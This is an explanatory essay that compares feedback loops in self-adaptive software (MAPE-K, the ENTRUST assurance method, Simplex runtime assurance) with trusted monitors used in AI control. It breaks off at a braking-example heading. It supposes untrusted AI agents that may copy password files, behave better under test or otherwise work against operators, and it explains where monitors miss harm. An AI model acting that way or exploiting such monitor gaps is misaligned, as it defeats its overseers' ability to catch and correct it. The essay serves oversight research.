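# From managing systems in self-adaptive software to trusted monitors for AI

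## What are a managing system and a trusted monitor?

Self-adaptive software changes its own configuration while it runs so that it keeps meeting its goals when conditions change. For example, a web service might add servers during a surge in traffic and remove them afterwards. Engineers usually build such software in two parts. The managed system does the work that users want, and the managing system monitors and adjusts it.

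AI developers use a similar split. One AI model carries out a task, often as an agent that runs commands and edits files with little human involvement. A second model or program, the monitor, reviews what the first one does and can flag or block it. In the classic version, the monitor is a weaker model that the operators trust, while the model it reviews is stronger and untrusted.

A managing system and a trusted monitor each supervise another system, and software engineers have spent some twenty-five years working out when such a supervisor can be relied on. The AI case differs in that the supervisor is usually a trained model, whose behaviour nobody wrote out as rules, and the system it supervises may be more capable than it is. How much of the older engineering carries over depends on how much of it these two differences rule out.

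### Two principles and four elements

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of self-adaptation. Weyns (2020), in the textbook *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems*, turns the two common readings into two principles and requires a self-adaptive system to satisfy both. The external principle is that the system, seen from outside, handles changes and uncertainties in its environment, in itself and in its goals with little or no human intervention. The internal principle is that the system is built from two parts. The first interacts with the environment and handles domain concerns, meaning whatever the users wanted the system for. The second is a feedback loop that interacts with the first part and handles adaptation concerns, which Weyns glosses as "concerns about the domain concerns". In a sensor network, for example, collecting the sensors' data is a domain concern, and doing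 so with as little energy as possible is an adaptation concern (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025, *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*).

The internal principle mostly determines which systems count as self-adaptive. Autonomous vehicles and teams of software agents also cope with change, but Weyns excludes them unless a distinct part of the system is responsible for adapting. An engineer can make them qualify by adding a feedback loop. By the same test, an AI model that rereads and corrects its own answer may look self-adaptive from outside, but it fails because the same model does both the work and the checking. A model with a separate monitor passes, at least in outline.

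Weyns's model of a self-adaptive system has four elements. The environment is the part of the world that the system senses and affects but its engineers do not control, such as users, networks and other companies' services. The managed system is the application itself. The adaptation goals are requirements for the qualities the application should keep, such as a maximum failure rate. They must be machine-readable because software will reason over them during operation. The feedback loop compares current conditions with those goals and makes changes. Weyns groups the goals and the loop as the managing system.

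The loop measures the managed system through probes and changes it through effectors. The builders of the managed system have to fit both, and they also have to make changes safe. The classic way to make a change safely is to wait for a quiescent state, when the part about to change has no activity in progress.

Most designs structure the loop as MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the four steps in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*. The monitoring step gathers data about the system and its surroundings. The analysis step checks whether the goals hold and, if they don't, evaluates the options for adapting. The planning step works out how to carry out the best option, and the execution step carries out the plan. All four steps share a store of knowledge, which typically holds models of the managed system that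 the loop keeps up to date. The steps need not be separate programs; Mahdavi Hezavehi notes that a design may combine analysis and planning in one decision-making component. In MAPE-K, monitoring means only collecting data, whereas a monitor in AI oversight also evaluates that data.

### The loop at work in a health service

Weyns illustrates this with a health-assistance service for patients at home. A device samples a patient's vital signs and sends them to a medical service for analysis. Depending on the result, the medical service calls a drug service, which has a pharmacy deliver new medication or change a dose, or an alarm service, which sends out medical staff. The patient can also call the alarm service directly with a panic button. Outside companies supply these services, usually several companies for each type, and their offers differ in cost and failure rate. Failure rates change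 with workload and network problems, so the best choice at launch may be a poor one a month later.

The managing system has two goals, which an exercise in the book specifies for a simulated version of the service: at most 10% of calls should fail, measured over 100 calls, and those calls should cost as little as possible.

Here is how the loop would work with some invented figures. Of every 100 calls, 70 go to the medical service, 20 to the drug service and 10 to the alarm service. The drug service fails once in its 20 calls, and the alarm service never fails. The workflow has been using medical provider A, the cheapest, which costs one cent a call and fails 4% of the time, so about four of every 100 calls fail in total. Then A becomes overloaded and its failure rate rises to 15%. The probes record the failures, and the monitoring step updates the figures in the knowledge store. The analysis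 step now expects 10.5 failures from A and one from the drug service, or 11.5 per 100 calls, which violates the goal. It then evaluates the alternatives. Provider B costs two cents a call and fails 8% of the time, which would bring the total to 6.6 failures. Provider C costs five cents and fails 1% of the time, for a total of 1.7. Both meet the goal, so the planning step selects B because it is cheaper. The execution step switches to B once no calls to A are in progress.

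The loop doesn't choose the safest provider because the goals don't reward a failure rate below 10%. They also count all failures equally. If the alarm service failed on all ten of its calls and nothing else went wrong, the total failure rate would be exactly 10%, and the loop would change nothing. An engineer who cared about emergencies would have to write a separate goal for them, because the loop can't add one.

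The loop above followed a reactive policy, in which it responds to a violation. Under a proactive policy, it would have tracked A's rising failure rate and switched before the total passed ten. Weyns also requires a fail-safe mode for cases where every provider fails too often or the loop can't find an acceptable combination in time. In this mode, the managing system switches to a degraded but safe configuration or asks a human operator what to do.

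People can also change the managing system itself. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% may only require changing a number. Adding a limit on response time takes more work, since the loop will need new logic and often new probes. Some designs place a second loop above the first, for instance to learn which providers tend to fail at certain hours.

### Where the split came from

Programs had built-in ways to handle failures long before anyone spoke of self-adaptation. A common example is exception handling, where specific code runs when an operation fails. At the end of the 1990s, Oreizy and colleagues argued for a more systematic way to modify running software than ad hoc patches. In Mahdavi Hezavehi's summary, their model had two concurrent processes, one to detect and handle changes and one to apply change consistently as the software evolved.

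In a keynote address in March 2001, IBM's head of research, Paul Horn, introduced the term "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) developed the idea. Software environments had reached tens of millions of lines of code, and installing, tuning and repairing them was approaching the limits of human ability, so the paper proposed that administrators state high-level objectives and let the systems manage themselves. The basic unit in its design is one or more "managed elements" controlled by an "autonomic manager", and MAPE-K derives from its diagram of that manager. The paper also popularised the four families of goals that textbooks still list: software should configure, optimise, heal and protect itself.

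Kephart and Chess thought that the line between manager and managed element might eventually "melt away" and leave fully integrated components. Instead, a distinct managing part has become half of the definition in the textbook account.

Garlan, Cheng and colleagues (2004) make the clearest engineering case for keeping the two apart. Their paper, *Rainbow*, presents a framework built at Carnegie Mellon University. They argue that internal mechanisms are costly to build and hard to modify because they are tightly bound to one application's code, and that they usually treat only local faults. An external controller has its own modules, which engineers can analyse, change and reuse, and it can be added to old systems whose source code is no longer available. Rainbow's probes feed "gauges" that update a model of the system's architecture, a graph of its components and the connections between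 them. A constraint evaluator checks the model periodically and triggers an adaptation engine if a constraint is violated.

One of their case studies is a set of web clients served by groups of servers. Each client's response time must stay below a maximum. When it doesn't, the strategy first checks whether the client's server group is overloaded, and if so adds a server. Otherwise it checks whether the connection has too little bandwidth, and if so moves the client to a better group. If neither is the problem, it does nothing. The strategy is about twenty lines of code, and a reader can work out in advance what it will do in every case.

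### Monitors for AI agents

The idea of a trusted model watching an untrusted one belongs to a field called AI control. *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the field looks for practical safeguards because current alignment methods (methods for making an AI system's aims match human intentions) cannot ensure that more capable systems will act safely. A model is "untrusted" if nobody assumes it is safe or cooperative, even if nobody has caught it doing harm.

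A company might use a strong model as an agent to repair a failing test in its software. The agent proposes one action at a time, such as opening a file, running a command or editing some lines. A weaker model that the company trusts, called the monitor, reads each proposal along with the task and judges whether the action fits. Nearly all of the actions do, and they go through. Then the agent proposes to copy a file of passwords to a folder outside the project. The agent may have an innocent reason, but the monitor flags the proposal because the action needs to be explained. The software around the two models then either refuses to run it or holds it until a person has looked.

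Current practice is broader than this sketch. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Monitoring should detect ordinary mistakes as well as attempts at unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, and a detection can trigger automated safeguards or human review. According to the primer, many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large language model now commonly does the reviewing, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. This reviewer may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts), or both.

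These monitors are already in wide use. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reports them at AI companies, third-party organisations and governments, where they follow AI systems through training, evaluation and deployment. Large developers stack several. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers for the company's internal traffic, namely activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with a human response after them. (An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals. It has only the name in common with the probes of self-adaptive software, which measure and leave the judging to the analysis step.)

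Having a weaker model monitor a stronger one is one design among several. Researchers study this design directly, and OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, for example, includes experiments in which a weak monitor reviews a strong agent. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent (one of the most advanced available) to monitor another. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of the agents developers run in-house. These practices matter a good deal for whether a monitor can be called "trusted".

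### The roles side by side

| | Managing system (health service) | Monitor (AI agent) |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Failure rates, costs and patterns of calls, as numbers from probes | Commands, outputs and often written reasoning, mostly as text |
| What counts as failure | A measured quality outside a stated limit | An action that is harmful, mistaken or beyond what the operators allowed, in the monitor's judgement |
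| What the supervisor may do | Replace a provider, change settings, switch to a fail-safe mode | Pass an action, flag it or block it |
| Where people enter | They set and change the goals, and decide when the loop finds no acceptable configuration | They write the monitor's instructions, review flagged actions and respond to incidents |
| Why the supervisor is trusted | Logic that engineers can read and sometimes prove correct; tests; record in service | Limited capability; tests; record in service |

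The rows on human involvement match most closely. Weyns gives the example of a managing system that detects a possible threat and checks with a human before it reconfigures anything. A monitor that holds an action for human review does nearly the same thing. Both fields can also use Mahdavi Hezavehi's distinction between a human in the loop, who carries out part of the managing system's work, and a human on the loop, who observes and steps in only when needed. A reviewer who must approve an AI agent's action before it proceeds is in the loop, while one who reads the day's alerts is on the loop.

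Managing systems and trusted monitors differ most in what they may do. A managing system mostly optimises and repairs, choosing from a repertoire of alternatives, and after a good adaptation the service continues without the patient noticing. A monitor mostly permits or stops actions. In MAPE-K terms, it has a monitoring step, a large analysis step and hardly any planning, because the possible responses are few and fixed beforehand. When it blocks the agent's command, the failing test is still failing, and somebody or something else has to finish the job. In this respect a monitor is more like runtime assurance, the safety-engineering practice of checking an unverified component in operation and overriding it when necessary.

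A trusted monitor's errors can also be harder to detect than a managing system's. After the health service switches from provider A to provider B, the next hundred calls will show whether the switch worked, and if it didn't, the loop can try again. If a monitor flags a harmless action, the person who reviews it will probably notice the mistake, but if it passes a harmful one, its records show an ordinary approval. The miss rate, the share of harmful actions that a monitor passes, is therefore much harder to observe in operation than the failure rate of a pharmacy's web service. A low average error rate is also not always enough for a monitor. Ten failed calls in a hundred may be tolerable when the system can repeat each call, but trying again does not undo the leak of a password file.

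Self-protection and AI monitoring also differ in what they protect, which the table does not show. Of the four families of goals, self-protection sounds the most like AI monitoring because it concerns attacks, but as Kephart and Chess describe it, the system defends itself against malicious attacks and cascading failures. In their account, the managed element may break or be attacked, but it is not the attacker. A monitor instead protects the operators and the outside world from the system it supervises, and its designers have to allow for the possibility that this system is working against them.

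### What "trusted" rests on

In AI oversight, a trusted monitor is one that its operators rely on not to work against them, however good or bad it is at detecting problems. monika_j and Hobbhahn, who propose that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies and test their safety claims, treat it as one claim that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and as a separate claim that the monitors are trusted. Loyalty is rarely a concern with a conventional managing system. A rule that moves a web client to a server group with more bandwidth cannot side with the client, so engineers who say they trust the rule mean that it is correct, or at least dependable.

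The reason for trusting a monitor that is most particular to AI is limited capability. The argument is that a sufficiently weak model could not plan and carry out something harmful on its own while pretending to cooperate, so its operators can rely on it even if they know little about its aims. This is a reasonable argument for the monitor's loyalty, but the same weakness may make it miss what the stronger model is doing. The argument also doesn't apply when one frontier model monitors another. A developer that uses its newest model as the monitor may get a more competent monitor, but it needs some other reason to call that monitor trusted.

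Testing and a track record can give grounds for trusting either a managing system or an AI monitor. Kephart and Chess expected trust in autonomic systems to grow by stages. At first the software would only collect information for human administrators. Later it would suggest actions, and as people's faith in it grew, they would let it make and carry out lower-level decisions. Kephart and Chess doubted that anyone could build a test system as large and complicated as the real one, and suggested running a new component in place, next to an established and trusted one with a similar function. A company could similarly compare an AI monitor's flags with those of human reviewers for some months before letting it block actions. A good record supports relying on either kind of supervisor only under conditions like those in which it earned that record. This restriction matters for a monitor because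 serious sabotage by an AI agent is hopefully rare in the record, and the next agent it supervises may be more capable than the last.

Proof is the strongest ground for trust, and it is where conventional managing systems have the clearest advantage over large language models. The response-time strategy in *Rainbow* consists of a few explicit tests and actions, so engineers can check it by reading it. They can also use formal verification to prove that a model of such logic has the properties they want. A large language model has no comparable text to check, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights set by training. It can be given instructions in English, but there is no guarantee that it will follow them.

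This advantage depends on how the managing system is built, however, and some researchers are moving away from the approach that provides it. Li and colleagues survey proposals to use language models inside the managing system to detect anomalies in logs, analyse the situation and plan adaptations, and even to have several models in different roles deliberate over a decision. A health service with such a loop would still satisfy the internal principle, since its two parts would be as distinct as before. But its engineers could no longer base their trust in the planner on having written its rules.

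## How is a managing system shown to be trustworthy?

Engineers who have written every rule of a managing system still have to show that the rules work together, so that the loop never freezes or abandons a plan halfway. They also have to show that the configurations the system chooses meet the goals. They can't fully show this before deployment, because many of the conditions it depends on, such as workloads and failure rates, become known only during operation.

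*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method that deals with both problems. According to the paper's survey, earlier methods mostly gave evidence about one aspect of a self-adaptive system: the platform that runs the loop, the loop's functions or its decisions. ENTRUST collects evidence about all three and uses it to support an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system meets a stated requirement in a stated setting. Industries such as nuclear energy, air traffic control and medical devices already use assurance cases for critical software.

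The method has seven stages. Before the system starts, engineers model the managing system and the system it will manage, check the model of the managing system, write as much of the assurance case as they can, then assemble and deploy the managing system. The last two stages repeat automatically during operation. The loop adapts the managed system, then completes the assurance case for the new configuration.

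### An underwater vehicle with three sensors

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the method with an unmanned underwater vehicle that gathers data about the ocean, such as its temperature or salinity. Operators can't communicate with it during a mission, so it has to cope with failures by itself. It carries three sensors that all measure the same thing. The managing system can switch each one on or off and can change the vehicle's speed, which affects how many measurements are accurate enough to use. It has four requirements:

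- **Throughput:** the vehicle should take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres.
- **Energy:** the sensors should use at most 120 joules per 10 metres.
- **Cost:** among the configurations that meet both limits, the vehicle should use the one with the lowest cost, *w*₁*E* + *w*₂/*speed*. *E* is the energy that the sensors use over 10 metres, and the two weights express how much the operators care about saving battery and finishing early.
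- **Safety:** if the loop finds no such configuration within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, the speed must drop to zero. The vehicle then waits until its sensors recover or an operator sends new instructions.

The safety requirement is an example of the fail-safe mode that Weyns asks of every managing system. It is the only one of the four requirements that engineers can verify before launch, because it concerns what the loop does when everything else has failed. Whether the vehicle meets the other three depends on measurement rates that nobody knows until it is in the water.

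### Checking the loop before launch

Testing runs a program on some of its possible inputs, while model checking searches every state that a model of the program can reach. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), describes what a model checker needs: a logical language for stating requirements, a description of the system as a set of states with transitions between them, and a procedure that searches the states exhaustively. The requirement holds for the model if the search finds no violation. If it finds one, most tools output a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads to the violation.

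ENTRUST models the loop as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Behrmann, David and Larsen's *A Tutorial on Uppaal* explains them with a lamp that is off, low or bright. Pressing the button when the lamp is off turns it to low and starts a clock. A second press makes the lamp bright if it comes within five time units, and turns it off if it comes later. A low lamp therefore doesn't always become bright eventually. A counterexample would be a user who waits six time units before pressing again.

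UPPAAL, the model checker this tutorial describes, checks properties written in temporal logic, which adds notions such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Two operators are enough to read the examples below. A□ *p* means that *p* is true in every state of every possible future. A◇ *p* means that *p* becomes true at some point in every possible future.

The underwater vehicle's loop consists of four automata, one for each step of MAPE. Engineers make them from reusable templates by filling in the parts specific to the vehicle. When a sensor's measurement rate changes, the monitoring automaton checks whether the change is large enough to matter and, if so, starts the analysis. The analysis automaton requests a check of the possible configurations and selects the best. If it finds none, or if its clock passes 2 seconds, it selects zero speed. The planning automaton lists the changes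 in a fixed order: switching on any new sensors, switching off those no longer needed, and adjusting the speed. The execution automaton carries them out.

Calinescu and colleagues used UPPAAL to check nine general properties that any such loop should have, together with the vehicle's safety requirement. These are three of the ten:

| In words | In logic |
|---|---|
| The loop never reaches a deadlock, a state in which no further action is possible however long it waits. | A□ not deadlock |
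| Whenever the planning step has assembled a plan, the execution step eventually carries it out. | A□ (Planner.PlanCreated → A◇ Executor.PlanExecuted) |
| Whenever the analysis has run for more than 2 seconds, the loop eventually plans for a speed of zero. | A□ (Analyzer.Analyse ∧ Analyzer.time > 2 → A◇ (Planner.Plan ∧ newConfig.speed = 0)) |

The formula for the safety requirement is weaker than the requirement itself. Calinescu and colleagues limit how far the vehicle may travel without proper measurements to the distance it could cover in 2 seconds at top speed, which is 10 metres at the highest speed they consider. But the formula uses "eventually", so it guarantees that the loop will plan a stop without limiting how long this takes. The property about plans guarantees that the loop will carry out the plan, also without a time limit. The method does not cover the vehicle's response time,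 so the vehicle's builders would have to show separately that it stays within the 10-metre limit.

UPPAAL also needs something for the loop to interact with, so engineers write stubs, simple automata that stand in for the sensors, the effectors and the program that checks configurations. The stubs have to trigger every possible path through the loop, because the search can't examine a path that they don't trigger. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019), a follow-up by two of the researchers behind ENTRUST, therefore limits its guarantees to the paths that the stubs exercise, and leaves it to the designer to make sure that the stubs behave like the real components.

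The main practical obstacle to model checking is the number of states. Clarke and colleagues explain that *n* processes with *m* states each can have *m*ⁿ combined states, so ten processes with ten states each may have ten billion. Researchers can search far larger spaces when a system has a regular structure, as many circuits do, but software tends to be less regular. The loop in ENTRUST is small enough to avoid this problem. On a laptop, UPPAAL took several minutes to check a typical property and less than 12 minutes to check the slowest.

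### Running the model that was checked

A programmer who turns a verified model into code by hand may introduce errors. ENTRUST avoids this step. A program that Calinescu and colleagues call a "trusted virtual machine" executes the four automata directly, so the same logic that UPPAAL checked steers the vehicle.

The guarantees hold only if the virtual machine executes the automata exactly as the modelling language defines them. Engineers can show this in different ways, and Weyns and Iftikhar mention methods from testing to formal proof. The ENTRUST team used a large test suite, which the virtual machine passed. This is weaker evidence than there is for the checked properties of the loop, and a bug that the tests missed could break a property that UPPAAL had established. Testing is still a sensible compromise, since every system built with the method can use the same virtual machine and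 one round of tests covers them all.

Some hand-written Java classes also remain, connecting the automata to the vehicle's sensors and effectors. UPPAAL doesn't check these classes because the stubs replace them during the search.

### Choosing among 147 configurations

Checking the loop in advance shows that it will select and carry out some configuration, but not that the configuration will be good enough. To assess that, the analysis step uses a second tool, PRISM, while the vehicle is running. PRISM is a probabilistic model checker, which analyses models of systems with random behaviour. It can calculate, for example, the probability of a failure or the average energy a task will use.

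The model of each sensor is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which the system moves from state to state after random delays. A sensor that is on takes measurements at a certain average rate. Each measurement uses some energy and has a certain probability of being accurate, which depends on the vehicle's speed. The engineers leave the measurement rates blank, and the monitoring step fills them in during the mission. PRISM then searches the model exhaustively and solves the resulting equations numerically. In its notation, the throughput requirement looks like this:

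R{"measure"} ≥ 20 [C ≤ 10/*speed*]

The vehicle takes 10/*speed* seconds to cover 10 metres. The formula requires the vehicle's expected number of accurate measurements in that time to be at least 20.

In the worked example, sensors 1, 2 and 3 initially take 5, 4 and 4 measurements per second, at 3, 2.4 and 2.1 joules each. The vehicle is using sensors 2 and 3 and travelling at 2.8 metres per second. It covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds and takes about 29 measurements in that time, not all of them accurate. Then sensor 3 deteriorates, and its rate falls to 1 measurement per second. The two sensors together take only about 18 measurements per 10 metres, so the vehicle would miss its target of 20 even if every measurement were accurate.

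The loop checks 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second for each of the seven possible combinations of active sensors, which makes 147 configurations. It discards those that break the throughput or energy limit and calculates the cost of the rest, with *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 200. The configuration with the lowest cost uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. They take nine measurements per second, or about 28 per 10 metres. The measurements use about 77 joules, and switching sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off uses another 11. The total of about 88 joules is well below the limit of 120. The loop makes the two switches and then raises the speed.

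The vehicle speeds up after losing most of a sensor because a higher speed reduces both parts of the cost function, as the sensors run for less time per 10 metres. For any given set of sensors, the lowest-cost permitted speed is therefore the highest one at which the vehicle still expects 20 accurate measurements. Sensor 1 is faster than sensor 3 was, so the vehicle can now travel faster and still meet that requirement. The weights matter only when the loop compares different sets of sensors.

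The loop raises the speed until the expected number of accurate measurements per 10 metres is close to 20, so random variation will leave many individual 10-metre stretches with fewer, which is not obvious from the requirement in plain English. If the operators needed 20 on nearly every stretch, their engineers would have to write a stricter formula, just as the health service would need a separate goal to protect its emergency calls. Model checking establishes whether a model satisfies a formula, but the engineers have to judge whether the formula expresses what they want.

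Checking all 147 configurations took less than 1.5 seconds, or roughly 10 milliseconds each, which fits within the 2-second limit. But the time grows exponentially with the size of the system. A vehicle with six sensors and the same 21 speeds would have 1,323 configurations, which would take about 13 seconds to check at 10 milliseconds each. The vehicle would therefore halt after every significant change in a sensor. Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for systems with up to hundreds of configurations. They expect to extend this range with faster techniques, such as storing recent results and checking likely future configurations ahead of time.

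Weyns and Iftikhar use statistical model checking, which takes less computation than searching all the states. The loop simulates the model many times and estimates the probability it needs, for instance to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Engineers can reduce the number of simulations if they accept a wider margin or lower confidence. As Weyns and Iftikhar apply it, the method doesn't deal with rare events, which simulations seldom produce unless engineers use special sampling techniques.

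### An assurance case that changes with the system

The assurance case combines these results into a single argument. ENTRUST uses Goal Structuring Notation for this, a standard diagram format in which a claim branches into narrower claims until each one is supported by evidence. Calinescu and colleagues give a small example for a heating system. The claim that its software is always safe branches into three narrower claims: the control function is safe, the monitoring function is safe, and the two are independent. Simulation supports the first claim, testing supports the second, and a formal proof supports the third.

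The argument for a self-adaptive system starts from the claim that the system satisfies its requirements at all times. To support this claim, the argument has to show that the current configuration satisfies each requirement and that, when conditions change, the managing system will plan and carry out a reconfiguration that satisfies them again. It also has to show that reconfiguring doesn't introduce new errors.

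Engineers turn this outline into a reusable pattern with gaps for the details of each system. Before launch, they can fill in the evidence about the loop and the vehicle's safety requirement, but the gaps for throughput, energy and cost stay open. When the loop switches to sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second, it adds this configuration and the PRISM results that justify it to the argument, then stores the new version. Auditors can later reconstruct why the vehicle was in a given configuration at a given time. In systems under human supervision, an operator can also read the argument before approving a major change.

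The complete argument draws on several kinds of support:

| What has to be true | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The loop's logic has the required properties. | Model checking with UPPAAL before launch |
| The virtual machine executes that logic correctly. | A test suite |
| UPPAAL and PRISM give correct answers. | Tests and a long record of use |
| The current configuration meets the limits at the lowest cost. | Results from PRISM after each adaptation |
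| The vehicle works properly and carries out commands. | Other assurance processes, which the method assumes |
| The requirements are correct and complete. | Other assurance processes, which the method assumes |

Exhaustive search supports the claims about the loop's logic and the current configuration. Even these claims depend on tools that engineers trust because of tests and experience. Such dependence is normal in safety engineering, and an assurance case helps by making it visible.

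### Results against a fixed configuration

Calinescu and colleagues tested the vehicle in a 2,100-second simulation with a series of sensor failures. Sensor 3 recovered from the failure described in the worked example, and the loop returned to the original configuration. When sensor 2 deteriorated, the loop replaced it with sensor 1 and set the speed to 3.1 metres per second. When sensors 2 and 3 deteriorated together, the loop used sensor 1 alone and slowed the vehicle to 2.1 metres per second. It briefly switched the other two sensors on from time to time, and returned to the original configuration once they had recovered.

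A vehicle that kept its original configuration throughout would have taken 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres while sensor 3 was impaired, 15 while sensor 2 was, and 7 while both were, all well short of 20. Leaving all three sensors on would have met the throughput requirement but broken the energy limit.

The team also ran 120 experiments on vehicles with three to six sensors, choosing the cost weights and the sensors' energy use at random. Whenever a suitable configuration existed, the loop found it and switched to it. When none existed, the vehicle stopped until a sensor recovered.

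To test the method in another field, they applied it to a foreign-exchange trading system with six services and two providers for each, which gives 64 configurations. At least 90% of the transactions had to succeed, and the services could take no more than 5 seconds in total. If the loop found no suitable configuration within 2 seconds, the system would skip the order to avoid trading on stale data. When the reliability of a market-data provider fell from 97.6% to 90%, the loop switched to one with 99.5% reliability. The higher reliability let it also replace the provider of economic analysis with one that was faster but slightly less reliable. Checking the configurations took just under the 2 seconds allowed.

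These results show that the loop made the right decisions in the simulations, but not how much the verification contributed, because the comparison is with a vehicle that never adapts. An unverified loop with a few simple rules for replacing sensors might have done nearly as well. The case for verification rests mostly on situations that nobody thought to simulate. Calinescu and colleagues also note that only their own research groups had evaluated the method, and that they hadn't tried it in real-world conditions, which would have to happen before anyone approached a regulator.

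### What the guarantee depends on

Formal verification needs formal requirements, and formalizing a requirement can easily lose some of its meaning, as in the two gaps described above, a stop without a deadline and a limit that holds only on average. In his part of the Turing lecture, Sifakis points out that software can check whether a set of requirements is consistent, but experts don't agree on what it would mean for one to be complete.

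The method also needs a system small enough to search. The loop has four automata and the vehicle has 147 configurations, and engineers deliberately kept both numbers small. The method would be much harder to apply to a managing system that learns its decisions from data.

The models have to be accurate too. Weyns and Iftikhar warn that the choice of configuration is only as good as the models behind it, and recommend testing or simulating the whole system as an additional check. In ENTRUST, the loop keeps the measurement rates up to date but doesn't revise the model's structure, which treats the three sensors as independent. If the sensors shared a power supply and tended to fail together, the loop could detect each failure after it happened, but its model wouldn't account for one failure making another more likely.

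Finally, Calinescu and colleagues are "assuming that the controlled system and its requirements are both correct". For the managed system, here the vehicle, this means that it reports its condition accurately and does what the loop tells it to do. Its sensors can still break, since the purpose of the loop is to deal with those failures. But if sensor 3 had slowed to one measurement per second and continued to report four, the loop would have changed nothing. The vehicle would have collected 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres while its assurance case recorded that it was meeting the requirement.

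This division of labour is reasonable for faults and changing conditions. Engineers have established ways to test sensors and effectors, and a faulty sensor doesn't behave better because someone is testing it. But a managed system that worked against its operators might behave better during tests. Its failures also need not follow a stable random pattern, whereas Weyns and Iftikhar assume that the managed system behaves randomly, with probability distributions that engineers know or can determine.

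Some of the evidence would still be valid then. The properties of the loop hold in every possible future of the model, including those in which the sensors send false readings. If the analysis runs for too long, the loop will still order the vehicle to stop. But the proof doesn't show that an uncooperative vehicle would obey the order.

Formal methods can represent an opponent to some extent. Calinescu and colleagues' tools support stochastic games, in which one player may act against another. An engineer would still have to specify the opponent's possible moves in advance, and neither of their two examples has an opponent. Weyns and Iftikhar exclude systems with "entities that pursue their own goals" from their scope, because these raise the separate question of how the elements of a system can establish that they are trustworthy. An untrusted AI model may be such an entity, and its operators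 use a monitor because they can't rule this out.

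## When can a simple component supervise one that nobody has verified?

ENTRUST's guarantees assume that the managed system works properly and carries out the commands it receives. Many engineers can't assume this, because the part of their system that does the work is a human or is too complex to verify. They instead use runtime assurance, which can override that part when necessary.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It switches between a simple subsystem and a high-performance one. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system has the safety of the simple subsystem and the features of the high-performance one.

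*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one too complicated to verify. To use the fast one safely, they have a small verified component hold the list and let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter any. When the fast program finishes, the component goes through the list once to check the order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, regardless of how the fast program works.

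Checking a command to a moving vehicle is harder, because often nobody can say whether the command is the correct one. Sha's solution is to check only whether a simple controller could still bring the vehicle under control after the command. Simplex therefore has three parts: an unverified advanced controller that normally drives, a verified baseline controller that serves as the fallback, and a verified decision module that switches between them. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with more than 25 years of service. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

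### Safe states and recoverable states

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this example to show why a supervisor can't simply check whether the system is safe now. It needs two sets of states:

- The safe set contains every state in which the safety property holds at this moment. For the car, these are all the states in which it hasn't hit the wall.
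- The recoverable set contains every state from which the baseline controller, if it took over now, would keep the system in the safe set indefinitely. For the car, these are the states in which it can still stop in time.

Every recoverable state is safe, but some safe states are not recoverable. (The names vary. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the constraint set and keep "safe set" for the smaller.)

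At the start of each period, the decision module chooses which controller will act until the next. It may choose the advanced controller only if the system is certain to stay in the recoverable set for the whole period. Otherwise it must choose the baseline controller.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it safe forever. The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in a recoverable state at the start of some period. If the advanced controller acts, the rule guarantees that the system is still recoverable at the end of the period. If the baseline controller acts, the system also stays recoverable, because a controller that can keep the system safe indefinitely from one state can also do so from every later state on the same path. The next period therefore starts in a recoverable state too, and so does every period after it. Since every recoverable state is safe,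 the system never leaves the safe set.

The module needs only a limit on what any controller could do to the system within one period, so this proof doesn't depend on the advanced controller's design or aims. For a car, the limit comes from the engine.

In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, NASA researchers Slagel, White and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove a general rule of this form. Engineers can apply it to a particular system by showing three things. First, the system must start safe, with either the switching condition satisfied or the baseline controller able to handle the current state. Second, any supervised run of the advanced controller must leave the system meeting that same requirement. Third, once the baseline controller takes over from a state it can handle, it must keep the system safe for as long as it runs. In their example of a vehicle approaching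 a wall, the advanced controller is modeled only as an unspecified acceleration with an upper limit. They report that they discovered how often the monitor has to sample the vehicle's state only by attempting the proof.

### A braking example

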